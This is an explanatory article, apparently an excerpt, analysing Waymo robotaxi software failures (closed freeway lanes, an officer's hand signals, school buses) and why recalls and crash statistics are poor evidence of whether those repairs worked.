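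On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety. It noted that the new incidents had happened after Waymo took corrective action over those in May. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other US markets too, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 19 November, it filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes but was still working on the remedy, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported the next day.

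There were 13 incidents in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn. Waymo had more cars by then and had expanded its California service in August, so the rate per freeway mile may have been lower. The summary of the filing lists no incidents between late June and the end of September. The June update may have helped with some types of closure, or a later release may have undone part of it. But the cars were still entering closed lanes in the autumn, and a regulator took them off the freeway.

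### A signal that the car didn't retain

Waymo filed another recall the same day, this one after a collision. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo stopped at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. Crossing traffic briefly blocked its view of the officer who had stopped it, and the intersection looked clear. According to AutoSpies, the car then rolled forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

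If the account of the collision is right, the Waymo detected the signal correctly but then stopped acting on it. A driver has to remember an instruction after the person who gave it is out of sight. The failure resembles the 2018 Uber crash, in which the software discarded the record of a pedestrian's movement.

The repair took six months, with Waymo sending out the update from mid-September to 6 November. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the two November recalls each covered 4,488 vehicles. By the end of November, the whole fleet had had the manual-traffic update for less than a month, and situations in which an officer disappears from view are probably uncommon, so it was too early to judge whether that repair worked.

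### Comparing the repairs

| Failure | Who noticed | Immediate step | Lasting change | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | Waymo's monitoring, then journalists and schools | Waymo refused to suspend service around schools | Hotfix, in all cars by 17 November 2025 | Violations continued, and NHTSA is reviewing the remedy |
| Driving into flooded water | Not stated | Weather and map restrictions on the same day | Still in development in May 2026 | Waymo paused service in two states in May |
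| Entering closed freeway lanes | Not stated for the spring incidents | Restrictions on freeway driving in April and May | Software update, in all cars by 29 June 2026 | Failures returned, and Waymo filed a new recall |
| Disregarding an officer's signal | A collision made the failure visible | Not stated | Software update, in all cars by 6 November 2026 | Too early to judge |

In three of the four cases, the cars detected at least some of what mattered. They stopped or slowed for school buses, detected the flood water and stopped for the officer. In the fourth, some cars failed to recognise a freeway construction zone, but others apparently prioritised a different hazard. Better cameras would therefore have solved only part of the problem. Engineers also had to decide what the cars should prioritise, such as whether a car should ever pass a school bus to clear the way for it.

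The school bus hotfix was like an overfitted patch. Robotaxis must remain stopped until a school bus's signals are off, and the hotfix dealt with one known way of breaking this requirement without ensuring that the vehicles would always meet it.

In Waymo's accounts, people made the main decisions. Engineers identified the school bus fault, one committee restricted freeway driving and released the hotfix, and the Safety Board decided on the recalls. Software may still have played a large role in finding examples, retraining or testing, which a company doesn't have to describe in a recall report. It is unclear from Waymo's school bus report whether engineers edited a rule or retrained a network.

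### Why the public cases are a biased sample

The four public cases aren't a random sample of Waymo's repairs, so the two failures among them don't establish a poor record. If Waymo's engineers find a fault in simulation and fix it before release, there may be no violation, recall or news story. Failed repairs are far more likely to become public because the fault recurs in front of witnesses.

Suppose a company repairs 100 faults in a year and five of the repairs fail. If all five failures become public but only three of the 95 successes do, an outsider would calculate a failure rate of 63% (five of eight), when the true rate is 5%. These numbers are invented, and the real rate could be much higher than 5%, but nobody can calculate it from recalls alone.

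The bias also depends on whether anyone outside the company records violations. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing cars, and the school district collected the evidence. Most streets have no similar system to record a car that cuts off a cyclist or ignores a temporary sign, so a repair for one of those failures could look successful only because nobody recorded the next violation. Waymo found the first school bus event itself, but the district's evidence was still valuable because it showed that violations continued after the company had called its fixes sufficient.

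Faults can also become public long after the company has dealt with them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* covers Waymo cars that hit gates, chains and similar barriers. The 2025 recall applies only to software older than the release of 7 November 2024, so newer software was already available when the report appeared. The school bus recall likewise came after the hotfix, and the manual-traffic recall came after that update. Because Waymo's repairs often come before its recalls, recall dates can't be used as the starting point for measuring how long repairs took.

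These cases all come from Waymo, whose larger fleet gives it more chances to fail in public, so comparing recall counts wouldn't show which company repairs its software best. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab a day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), but an investigation is not a documented repair, and a car in service for one day has hardly any repair history.

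### How a failed repair can coexist with a low crash rate

Waymo answers criticism of these failures with its crash record. It told The Independent that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human benchmarks. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* cites the company's claim of 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Neither report explains how Waymo calculated its figure.

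A fair comparison uses a human crash rate from similar driving conditions and counts crashes the same way for both groups. People often don't report minor crashes, so comparing every scrape in a robotaxi's log with police reports about human drivers would make the robotaxi look worse than it is. Serious injuries are less likely to go unreported, but they are rare enough for chance to matter. Suppose human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo had two. That is 95% fewer, but with only two crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 82% to 99%.

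The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although the number of accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars. This outside analysis supports the claim that the cars are getting safer per mile, but it doesn't test the claim that they are 12 or 20 times safer than people, because that requires a comparison with human drivers.

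Even if Waymo's figures are exactly right, they are little evidence of whether the repairs worked. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault or from the autumn incidents in closed freeway lanes, so those failures add nothing to a crash count. A fleet that covers 4 million miles a week drives 208 million miles a year. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 160 injuries at RAND's figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and a fleet with 90% fewer would cause 16. If, to use invented numbers, the fleet also passed 50 stopped school buses illegally and one such pass in 1,000 injured a child, the expected total would rise from 16 to 16.05, which is too small a change to show in any crash statistic whether engineers had repaired that fault.

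The failed repair doesn't show that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers. On 12 January, one Waymo car and five vehicles driven by people passed the same school bus in Austin. Before deciding on the December recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses improperly, and the company says it wants to do better than them. Comparing the cars with human drivers is a reasonable way to judge whether robotaxis make the streets safer overall. But the law requires every driver to stop, and the comparison can't show whether Waymo's cars had started to obey it, which is what the Austin school district was asking.

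A crash can also happen without a fault in the software. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo says that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. It also claims that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating the crash, including whether the car should have been driving more slowly near a school when children were arriving. If they decide that it should have, Waymo will have a fault to repair even though the braking worked. The crash will count in the company's injury statistics either way.
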